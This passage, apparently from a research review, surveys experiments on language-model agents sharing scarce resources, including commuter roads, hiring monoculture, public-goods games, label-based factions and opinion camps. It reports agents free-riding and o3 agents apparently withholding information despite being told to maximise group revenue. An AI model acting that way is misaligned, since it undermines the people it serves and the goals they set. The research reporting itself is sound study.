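The types also follow the prompts fairly closely. Optimists became "Opportunistic" in 73% of cases and trend-followers in 74%, while 58% of risk-averse agents became "Conservative". An agent that stays home after its prompt says it prefers to is following an instruction, so calling this an emergent character overstates it. The match is looser for the other personalities. Only 36% of pessimists became "Conservative", and 52% of contrarians became "Opportunistic", perhaps because they expected others to stay away after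 crowded rounds. Neutral agents, which were given no personality, most often became "Aggressive" (43%), the type that most resembles capacity matching.

The link between personality and type is highly significant in a statistical test that treats the 154 agents as independent observations. But agents in the same run respond to one another's choices, so the evidence is weaker than the test result indicates, as Mori and Johnson point out.

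The types may also partly reflect the exact wording of the prompts, although minor rephrasings in pilot studies gave consistent tendencies. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a more systematic check for a different game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The check presents the same personality as prose, a list or a table, and varies how the instructions frame the game, to see whether conclusions about cooperation hold. A similar check here could show whether the three types depend on how the prompt presents a personality.

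Mori and Johnson claim in their abstract that agents do worse "as a result of forming tribes". Another problem with this claim is that the types are defined partly by how often an agent requests access during an overload. Agents in frequently overloaded runs are therefore more likely to count as "Opportunistic", even if they request access no more often than agents elsewhere, so the category can't explain the overloads.

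### Two results that don't fit together

In one batch of runs with larger models and four agents, 19 of the 20 agents were of the "Aggressive" type. Mori and Johnson take this to mean that larger models in groups of four tend to make moderately frequent requests with relatively high success. Yet they also report that larger models in groups of four overloaded a capacity of two in 72.5% of rounds.

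With four agents and a capacity of two, at least three of the four agents request access in every overloaded round. An overload rate of 72.5% therefore means that the average agent requests access during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds. The average for "Aggressive" agents is 20.6%.

Even if the 19 agents had the highest rates in the "Aggressive" type, the 20 agents could not average 54%. Their rates would have to add up to about 10.9, and the one agent outside the type could supply at most 1, so the other 19 would need at least 9.9. The rates of all 42 members of the type add up to only about 8.7 (42 × 0.206).

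The two results can both be right only if they come from different runs. If the 19 agents were typical of their type and shared a capacity of two, they overloaded it in at most about 33% of rounds, which is close to the 31.25% expected from capacity-matching randomisation. Larger models would then have done far worse than chance in one set of runs and about as well as chance in another. Reporting each run's overload rate, capacity, personalities and method of adding randomness would help to explain the difference.

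## When more capable agents leave the group worse off

Mori and Johnson's larger models overloaded a shared resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for their smaller ones, but the two sets of runs differed in more than model size. Other experiments show the effect of a particular ability more clearly. "More capable" can mean a larger model, more reasoning before each choice, a better forecast, or a better way of learning from experience. Each of these has harmed the group in some settings and helped it in others.

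### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini commute to work for 60 simulated days. Each morning, every agent chose one of two identical roads without knowing what the others would choose. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a share p of the commuters takes one road, the average travel time in minutes is

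60 + 160(p − ½)²

When commuters split evenly between the two roads, the average trip takes 60 minutes, the lowest possible, and no commuter can save time by changing roads. Neither road has a fixed capacity, but as in the minority game, a commuter does best on the road that fewer others choose.

Each agent saw a traffic broadcast, the road it had taken on each of the last five days, and how long each trip took. Ezaki and colleagues tried four broadcasts, with ten runs of each, and always prompted agents to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

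| Broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average share on the busier road | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 73% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 63% | 64 min |
| The tip plus a warning | 4% | 97% | 95 min |

The one-sentence warning said that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. It cancelled almost all the benefit of having a broadcast. Agents choosing by coin flip would have averaged 60.8 minutes, so the language models did worse than chance under all four broadcasts.

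With no broadcast, almost every agent changed roads every day and the crowd moved back and forth, but with the warning, almost none changed. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 if it were the only one to switch, yet agents hardly ever did. In groups of 20, agents changed roads only 3% of the time after a slow day, while the few that had a fast day on the emptier road went back to the crowded one the next morning.

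The warning of a rush to the empty road prevented that rush, because agents that expected it stayed where they were. The road remained empty, so the next broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. In one run, 89% of the reasons that agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although these stated reasons may not be what produced their choices.

In Arthur's bar, agents replace a forecasting rule that keeps failing with a better one. Ezaki and colleagues saw nothing similar when they continued all ten runs to day 100, and the agents still averaged 96 minutes. Longer personal histories and a record of past tips did not break the pattern either. The wording of the warning did matter, since one paraphrase had the same effect as the original but another gave only 83 minutes.

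The pattern depended more on the current message than on habit. When travel times replaced the warning on day 31, at least 96% of agents switched to the empty road that same day and crowded it. The swings then shrank, and travel times soon averaged 67 to 74 minutes. When the warning replaced travel times, no agent in five runs chose the emptier road on the first day.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents reacted to the warning in the same direction but less strongly. It cut the share that took the recommended road from about 25% to 13%. Mean travel time rose by only three and five minutes, respectively, partly because these agents' choices also varied less from day to day.

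### Warning only some of the agents

The warning did less harm, and could even help, when only some agents received it. About 70% of agents that saw yesterday's travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of agents that saw the warning. If a fraction x receives the warning and the rest see travel times, the roads should balance when

0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 0.5

which gives x = 0.30. In groups of 20, mean travel time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. Groups of 50 did best with 12 agents warned.

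The warned agents act as an anticrowd to the others, although all of them run the same model. Giving agents different information can therefore partly replace using different agents. With five of 20 agents warned, the equation predicts that the busier road will carry 53% of the traffic, but it carried 64%. This result was also no better than giving everybody the plain tip, which doesn't require choosing whom to warn.

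More information did not always help. Adding yesterday's travel times to the plain tip raised the mean from 64 to 80 minutes, because the share of agents following the tip rose from 54% to 82%. Adding the same figures to the warning lowered the mean from 95 to 86 minutes.

### Reasoning in an older and a newer model

Ezaki and colleagues then changed how much the models reasoned before each choice. The game, the messages and the underlying model stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence on the effect of reasoning. The table shows averages over five runs with the warning.

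| Model and reasoning setting | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | 6% | 91.5 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 26% | 70.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium | 21% | 74.7 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, none | 19% | 78.4 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium (its default) | 7% | 89.5 min |

Reasoning reduced crowding in GPT-5.4 mini but increased it in the newer GPT-6 Luna. At its default setting, Luna settled on one road in all ten runs, five with the warning and five with only the tip. With only the tip, turning on reasoning raised Luna's mean travel time from 67.8 to 92.4 minutes.

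Luna may have worked out the warning for itself. When it reasoned about the plain tip, 88% of its stated reasons in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Ezaki and colleagues could not check this directly, because OpenAI reports the amount of a model's reasoning but not its content.

Thinking further ahead would not necessarily help. Each agent should take the road it expects the others to avoid, whether or not the tip recommends it. If all 50 agents reason the same number of steps ahead, they all choose the same road. They can prevent this only by differing from one another or by randomising.

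GPT-5.4 mini seems to have randomised more when it reasoned. Every agent took the recommended road on more than 10% of days, whereas without reasoning most did not. The agents still took it at very similar rates, more similar than if each had chosen independently with the same probability. If each agent takes the recommended road 26% of the time, the formula gives about 69 minutes, close to the observed 70. So reasoning helped this model without dividing its agents into opposing camps. The benefit did not grow steadily with reasoning effort, since medium did slightly worse than low.

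### People on the same roads

People handled the warning much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people into 12 groups of 20 and paid a bonus for short travel times. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes over 40 rounds. The other six saw the tip and the warning and averaged 61.8. Choosing by coin flip would average 62.0 minutes in a group this size. With the same two messages, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively. The comparison is not entirely even, because the instructions for people did not ask them to anticipate other drivers.

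On average, people chose the emptier road 51% of the time with either message, but individuals had different and fairly stable habits. The correlation between a person's tendency in the first and second halves of the game was 0.73 with travel times and 0.81 with the warning, compared with 0.14 and 0.23 for the agents. These differences could have kept the roads balanced, but the experiment did not test this. People also did not split into the two extreme groups seen in the evolutionary minority game. With the warning, only 11 of 120 people took the recommended road in fewer than 10% of rounds, and only nine took it in at least 90%.

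Another 240 people then played in 24 groups that also included GPT-5.4 mini agents. Everybody received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The table also includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| Agents and people in a group of 20 | People's mean time | Agents' mean time | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 agents, 20 people | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
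| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |
| 20 agents, 0 people | – | 96 min | 96 min |

In the groups with 15 agents, people took the road that the agents avoided in 91% of rounds. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The actual results were close to this, so the people could have done little more to relieve the crowded road. They benefited from the agents' mistake, while someone who had delegated the commute to one of these agents would have had a longer trip.

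Here the opposing groups are people and AI agents, and neither needed to know who belonged to which. The agents kept to one road, and the people learned that the other was usually empty. People had little idea what share of the whole group was agents. When the true share was 25%, 50% and 75%, their estimates averaged 63%, 67% and 69%.

Crowding was worse with 15 agents than with five in all eight sets of groups that Ezaki and colleagues compared. Their statistical test assumes these sets are independent, but some of them shared recruitment sessions, which weakens the test's result.

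### Better forecasts and faster learning

The commuters' warning was misleading, but an accurate forecast can also harm a group if everybody uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a common algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

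They prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if neither used it. First, a second opinion must be useful, meaning that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on it. Second, a firm hiring second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

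For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluators then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%.

| Average value of a firm's hire | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
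| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, but if both firms use it, each gets 1.236 instead of the 1.241 they would get if both used evaluators. The loss is about half a percent. In this example, it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first about 61% of the time, so the algorithm does harm when it is only slightly better than the evaluators.

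Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a more general limit on the damage. With any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the people hired in equilibrium is at least half the best achievable, provided each source tends to rank candidates correctly. This is some reassurance about firms that respond sensibly to their incentives, but not about the commuters. They were not in equilibrium, since almost any of them could have saved over an hour by switching.

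Better learning can also make a group less stable. Arthur's bar-goers kept the forecasting rules they started with, but Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, let 100 agents improve theirs. Before each decision, an agent made slightly altered copies of its ten rules, kept the ten rules with the smallest errors over the last 12 weeks, and repeated this ten times. It then acted on the best rule.

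Attendance averaged 56.3 over 300 simulations of 982 weeks each, and none settled at 60. In a typical simulation, attendance had a standard deviation of 17.6, compared with the 12.8 that Zambrano measured with Arthur's code. By the formula for correlated choices, 17.6 implies an average correlation of about 0.12 between agents, twice the figure for Arthur's agents. A plausible reason is that all the agents kept refitting their rules to the same 12 weeks. But their rules also came from a different family than Arthur's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

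Crowding also depends on what agents learn from. In simulations without language models, Ezaki and colleagues had commuters learn from their own travel times and favour the faster road. Without a broadcast of travel times, these commuters stayed close to an even split, with 56% on the busier road. When they received the previous day's times for both roads, they moved to the faster one together, and the busier road carried 94%. The same broadcast had reduced crowding among the language-model agents.

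Longer memories in the minority game likewise helped a population only up to a point. In Johnson's experiment, learning reduced overloads only when capacity was above about half the population.

### Reasoning when free-riding pays

On the two roads, agents passed up a large private gain. In a public-goods game, pursuing private gain leaves the group worse off. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. Overusing a shared resource has the same structure if one agent gets the benefit and everybody shares the harm.

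In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play such a game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2 tokens on average and free-rode 69% and 51% of the time, respectively.

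These models differ in more than reasoning, however. The three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini, another reasoning model, are more comparable, and there the trend in contributions was the opposite. As effort increased, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens per round. At the highest setting, agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

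Without punishment, contributions of 12.6 tokens would have earned each agent about 47.5, so punishment probably explains the loss. Each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the recipient. The agents at the highest setting contributed more but spent much of the benefit on punishment. The experiment included only one run at that setting.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, made a more direct comparison by adding reasoning steps to a single model, GPT-4o. In a one-round game with four players and a doubled pot, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time with 15 reasoning steps. The steps may have changed its goal as well as its reasoning, because GPT-4o wrote them itself and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

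They also compared conventional models with reasoning versions from the same companies. Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, though only slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose contribution rate fell from 99% to 93%. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1, and it fell from 100% to 2% between two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

When the game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four agents using o1, a more capable model, earned an average of 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned in total.

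Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on the agents' goal. In a single round of Li and Shirado's game, a player gets back only half of each point it contributes, so keeping the points is correct if it cares only about its own earnings. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no explicit goal, so their results may reflect the models' default goals as much as how well the models reason.

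### When foresight and cooperation help

Even a selfish agent has a reason to limit its use of a renewable resource, because overuse now leaves less for later. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation of this situation. As *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, agents fish from a common stock for up to 12 simulated months, alternating between simultaneous harvests and free discussion. The game ends early if the stock collapses.

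Few models kept the resource going. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of harvesting. It also describes work from 2025 in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a common resource better than short-sighted ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that smaller models consistently exhausted the resource. Capability helps here because the agents fail to see that the resource will run out. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from other experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

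Agents can also cooperate over a shared network if the prompt tells them how. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for network capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a share of the capacity in proportion to that bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, then in equilibrium each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

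Agents that maximised their profit for one round settled on the equilibrium. In a ten-round game with a different prompt, they moved towards low bids and nearly the best possible joint profit. But this prompt explained that everyone would benefit if they all lowered their bids, suggested a low bid as a signal, and told agents to punish any opponent that exploited them. The experiment shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan they were given, but it doesn't show that they would come up with one themselves.

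Cooperation also broke down when agents could see only the total of all bids, much as Mori and Johnson's agents saw only total attendance. The low bids did not relieve congestion, because the agents divided the same capacity at a lower price.

Stronger models can do badly even when agents lose nothing by cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing carried no penalty, and agents kept the information they shared. In the prompt, they told all agents to maximise the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a program that always cooperated, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

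Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

To find out why models failed, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. They conclude that it withheld information. But the automation itself may have disrupted the agents, because o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, yet fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the program made the requests.

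### Conditions for harm

Most of the harm occurred because agents that needed to act differently made the same choice, or because agents benefited themselves at the group's expense. These findings do not support a general rule that capable agents harm groups. Five conditions make these kinds of harm more likely.

The agents are similar, so they can make the same choice even when they are rewarded for differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, language models and people were rewarded for answering open questions, such as naming a city, differently from their partners. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed to pick something obscure, so understanding the task was not enough to prevent matches.

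The agents respond to a shared signal, which does not have to be a broadcast. When the 50 commuters received no broadcast, each could still tell from its own travel time which road was crowded, and nearly all of them switched together. Giving about 30% of the agents a different message reduced crowding without changing the model.

The task requires the agents to act differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, copies of one model matched 72% of the time when matching earned the reward, compared with 31% for people. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show why separating is harder. If N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

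(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Two agents that use the same strategy and choose independently among eight targets can pick different targets at most 87.5% of the time, however well they reason, but they can pick the same target 100% of the time. Predicting each other did not solve the problem. Agents predicted their partner's target correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to choose the same one, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones.

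The agents have no agreed way to take turns or divide the work, and labels alone did not provide one. In Yuan and colleagues' game, two agents called Leader and Follower completed none of the episodes in which they had to divide the targets, at least when the model's output was not randomised. When each agent instead used its role and the visible situation to work out who should do what, the success rate across all versions of the game was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when agents predicted one another. In GovSim, the same change raised the agents' total gain from 207 to 400.

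Individuals benefit from overusing a shared resource, which can harm the group even if its members are different. For example, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners but lowered the group's total. On the two roads, by contrast, almost any agent would have gained by moving to the empty road, so self-interest would have reduced the crowding.

The list is not complete, because Yadav and colleagues' o3 agents did worse than a group of weaker models even though they had no scarce resource to compete for and nothing to gain by withholding information.

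## Factions formed by labels, shared history and conversation

Groups can form even when agents have nothing to compete for. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents divided because they could see one another's labels, had watched their group's behaviour or held different evidence. In one of the experiments, they gathered into groups just by talking. Only that experiment included a resource with limited capacity, so the others show how groups form but not how they affect demand.

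### Agents that can see one another's labels

Del Giudice and colleagues formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open models, such as Gemma and Qwen. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two others of its choice. In one game, the agents had 20 rounds to give a single leader at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they removed one agent at a time by a two-thirds vote until only a few remained. The whole group won or lost together, and the prompts did not mention forming subgroups. Some groups saw no labels, some saw every agent's true model family, and some saw shuffled family names.

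To detect factions, the researchers drew a network of agreement. If agent 1 writes to agent 2 in four rounds, and agent 2 votes the same way in the round after three of them, the link from 1 to 2 has a strength of 0.75. A setting counted as factional only if it met two conditions. First, links had to be stronger between agents with the same label than between agents with different labels. Second, an algorithm divided the agents into closely linked communities without using the labels, and these communities had to match the labels better than chance. The matching score is 1 if communities and labels coincide and about 0 if they are unrelated.

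All 24 settings with visible labels met both conditions, whether the labels were true or shuffled, and none of the 12 settings without labels did. Matching scores were at most 0.08 without labels. With true labels, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the leader game and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also produced factions, so the reputations of the model families can't be the cause. In one run with shuffled labels, a Qwen model labelled as a GPT agent in its prompt wrote that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence".

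For unlabelled groups, the researchers compared the communities only with the true model families, so they would have missed a split along any other line. The link measure also counts two agents that never write to each other as having zero agreement, so a high score can mean that agents mostly wrote to their own side, not that their own side persuaded them more easily. In a separate test, the models assigned a higher probability, given what they had read, to the votes of peers that shared their visible label, which suggests that persuasion did play a part.

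Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no individual stakes, but desirable places were limited. Only one agent could be leader and speak to humans for the whole group. With 12 agents in equal families, the removal game ended when three remained, which left exactly enough places for one family. Unlabelled agents faced the same limits and did not split by family, so the limits alone were not enough to cause that split. The limits may still have made the labels more divisive, since factions were stronger in the removal game.

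Visible labels also made the groups less successful.

| Share of runs that succeeded | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a leader, 9 agents | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Choosing a leader, 12 agents | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Choosing a leader, 25 agents | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Removing agents, 9 agents | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Removing agents, 12 agents | 83% | 50% | 58% |
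| Removing agents, 25 agents | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that success fell from 96% to 81%. Those figures match the averages of the first five rows, and the 12-agent removal game accounts for more than two-fifths of the fall. True labels did more damage than shuffled ones in some settings, perhaps because agents with the same true label run the same model and tend to reason alike.

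The labels hurt performance even when the task had a correct answer. In a version based on 198 graduate-level science questions, the group submitted its elected leader's answer. With labels, success fell from 82% to 75% for groups of nine agents and from 72% to 64% for groups of 12. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round it adopted the wrong answer, which the group later submitted.

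### What agents have seen their group do

An agent gives up nothing by voting for another agent with the same label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a label still matters when an agent must give something up to favour another. The study used the minimal-group method from psychology, in which researchers assign people to arbitrary groups and ask them to divide money or points between members.

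Each of Chen's societies had eight agents in two groups with names like Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made separate test decisions. It had to give away all ten points in the free version of the task but could keep some in the costly version. Favouritism is the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other group.

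The table separates the favouritism that a visible label produces on its own from the favouritism that the log adds.

| Points of favouritism | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
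| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the 15 OpenAI models, 12 showed a label effect above three points when giving was free, and in all 12 the effect was much smaller when giving was costly. According to Chen, every earlier one-shot study of this kind with language models had made giving free.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because agents that keep points have fewer to divide. In a follow-up test of the prompt, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. They therefore gave roughly 4.3 points to their own side and 1.7 to the other, so their own side still received about 72% of what they gave. An effect of 6.2 in the free version corresponds to 81%. The label's effect fell more in points than in how agents divided what they gave. History has the opposite effect on the totals, because agents that had seen a log usually kept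 less for themselves, which left more points for favouritism.

The groups in the live games were arbitrary and differed only in their labels, so the labels must have started the favouritism that agents later saw in the log. Chen concludes that a label alone has little effect once giving leaves the giver with less, but this is true only of the label's direct effect.

Chen replaced the live rounds with scripted ones to find out what agents learn from the log. The agents then divided points between two candidates whose names they knew but whose labels they could not see.

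| Favouritism after a scripted history | Own group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
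| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

When agents saw their own group favour the other side, all 18 models did the same. In the last column, each group favours itself, but one insider has treated the agent badly and one outsider has treated it well. The 11 stronger OpenAI models sided with that outsider, and the four smallest sided with their own group.

Chen interprets the results as agents conforming to what they have seen their group do. Simple reciprocity could explain much of the pattern, since an agent whose group favours the other side has presumably received little from its own side. The live games provide better evidence for conformity, because most models in them also favoured strangers who carried their group's label and had never given them anything.

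A model that shows almost no favouritism in live play may still copy it from other agents. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 live replies, so its societies never produced any favouritism to copy. When it was shown a scripted history of favouritism, its own favouritism rose to 5.6 points. The figure was 5.0 when the history contained only other agents' choices, and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own. A society that mixed Astra with a model that starts out biased might therefore divide, although Chen did not test this. Opus 5.5 was more resistant, copying generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own.

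Chen's agents could also choose to leave a group, whereas in Johnson's experiment a program moved agents when their loyalty fell. Chen's agents rarely left without a reason. Of 2,304 free offers to change groups, agents on eight of the 15 OpenAI models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. After a scripted history in which two members of their own group mistreated them and the rest went along with it, 92% to 100% of agents on 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave.

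### Camps that form from different evidence

Agents can also split without labels or shared history. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), agents try to identify a hidden national flag, but each sees only a small piece of it. A red and white piece, for example, may fit several flags. The agents talk in pairs, exchanging a guess and a one-sentence reason, and each remembers the last eight messages it heard.

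Pavlova and Tanaka ran the game about 40 times at each population size, with GPT-4o as every agent. They counted a run as a consensus if at least 85% of agents gave the same answer, and as two camps if there was no consensus and at least two countries each had 25% of the agents. Opinion was more scattered in the remaining runs. The ranges in the table show how the results change with higher or lower thresholds.

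| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Small groups often agreed on a wrong answer, while large groups tended to split between the true country and a plausible rival. The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16. With about 40 runs per group size, each percentage has a standard error of about eight points. The increase in splits into two camps is too large to be chance, but the decline in correct consensus could be chance.

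Their explanation is that some agents see a piece that seems to settle the question, and those agents rarely change their minds. The others copy what they hear. If each agent has a probability a of seeing a piece that points firmly to the rival country, the chance that nobody in a group of N does is

(1 − a)ᴺ

In the paper's main example, about 16% of agents see such a piece and about 29% see one that points firmly to the truth. Both kinds of stubborn agent are present in 34% of groups of four and 93% of groups of 16. Neither kind can convert the other, and their messages keep both answers in circulation among the undecided agents. The theory predicts the peak in accuracy less well. It produces a peak only when Pavlova and Tanaka give it the evidence from each actual run, and that peak is at 32 agents instead of 16.

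Here the second camp is simply wrong, because the flag has one correct answer, whereas the forecasters at Arthur's bar needed to disagree.

Camps can form even when all agents see the same things. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which 100 simple learners exchange opinions. Agreement builds trust, and agents move towards the views of those they trust and away from those they distrust. From a random start, the population divides into two camps unrelated to the arbitrary labels the agents carry. If enough agents are sufficiently biased towards their own label, the camps form along the labels instead. This suggests that labels can determine where a population splits even if they don't cause the split, which is another reason to check whether unlabelled groups divide along lines other than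 model family.

### Twenty agents around a bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, did include a limited resource, a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. They placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with the bar in the middle and let them move and talk to others nearby for 1,000 steps. The prompt set no goal, and only agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable.

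Most agents headed for the bar anyway. Many first gathered outside in groups and told one another that they were waiting for more to join. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the comfortable level. As Mori and Johnson point out, the study has no mathematical benchmark. A simple benchmark would be 20 agents that are each inside with probability 0.55, which makes average attendance 11, the highest comfortable number. Those agents would crowd the bar 41% of the time, whereas the agents in the study ended up crowding it most of the time.

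Takata and colleagues take the agents' movements as evidence of sensible strategies. Agents inside the bar stayed put 76% of the time when it was comfortable and 42% when it was crowded, which looks like a response to crowding. Agents outside stayed put 39% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 81% when it was crowded, but they couldn't directly tell whether it was crowded. Their behaviour more likely reflects timing. Early on, the bar was empty and agents were walking towards it. By the time it filled up, those still outside had settled into groups.

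These groups did not oppose one another, and scarcity did not cause them. When the researchers changed "bar" to "library" and left everything else the same, including the limit of 12, agents mostly went in one by one without gathering first. The groups seem to have come from what the model had learned about how people behave at bars.

Who can talk to whom may also matter. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used choice probabilities taken from four language models to simulate large populations that had to agree on a word. In one case, the population stayed divided when any two agents could meet but agreed when each agent had only a few fixed contacts.

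### Whether agents are repeating what they have read

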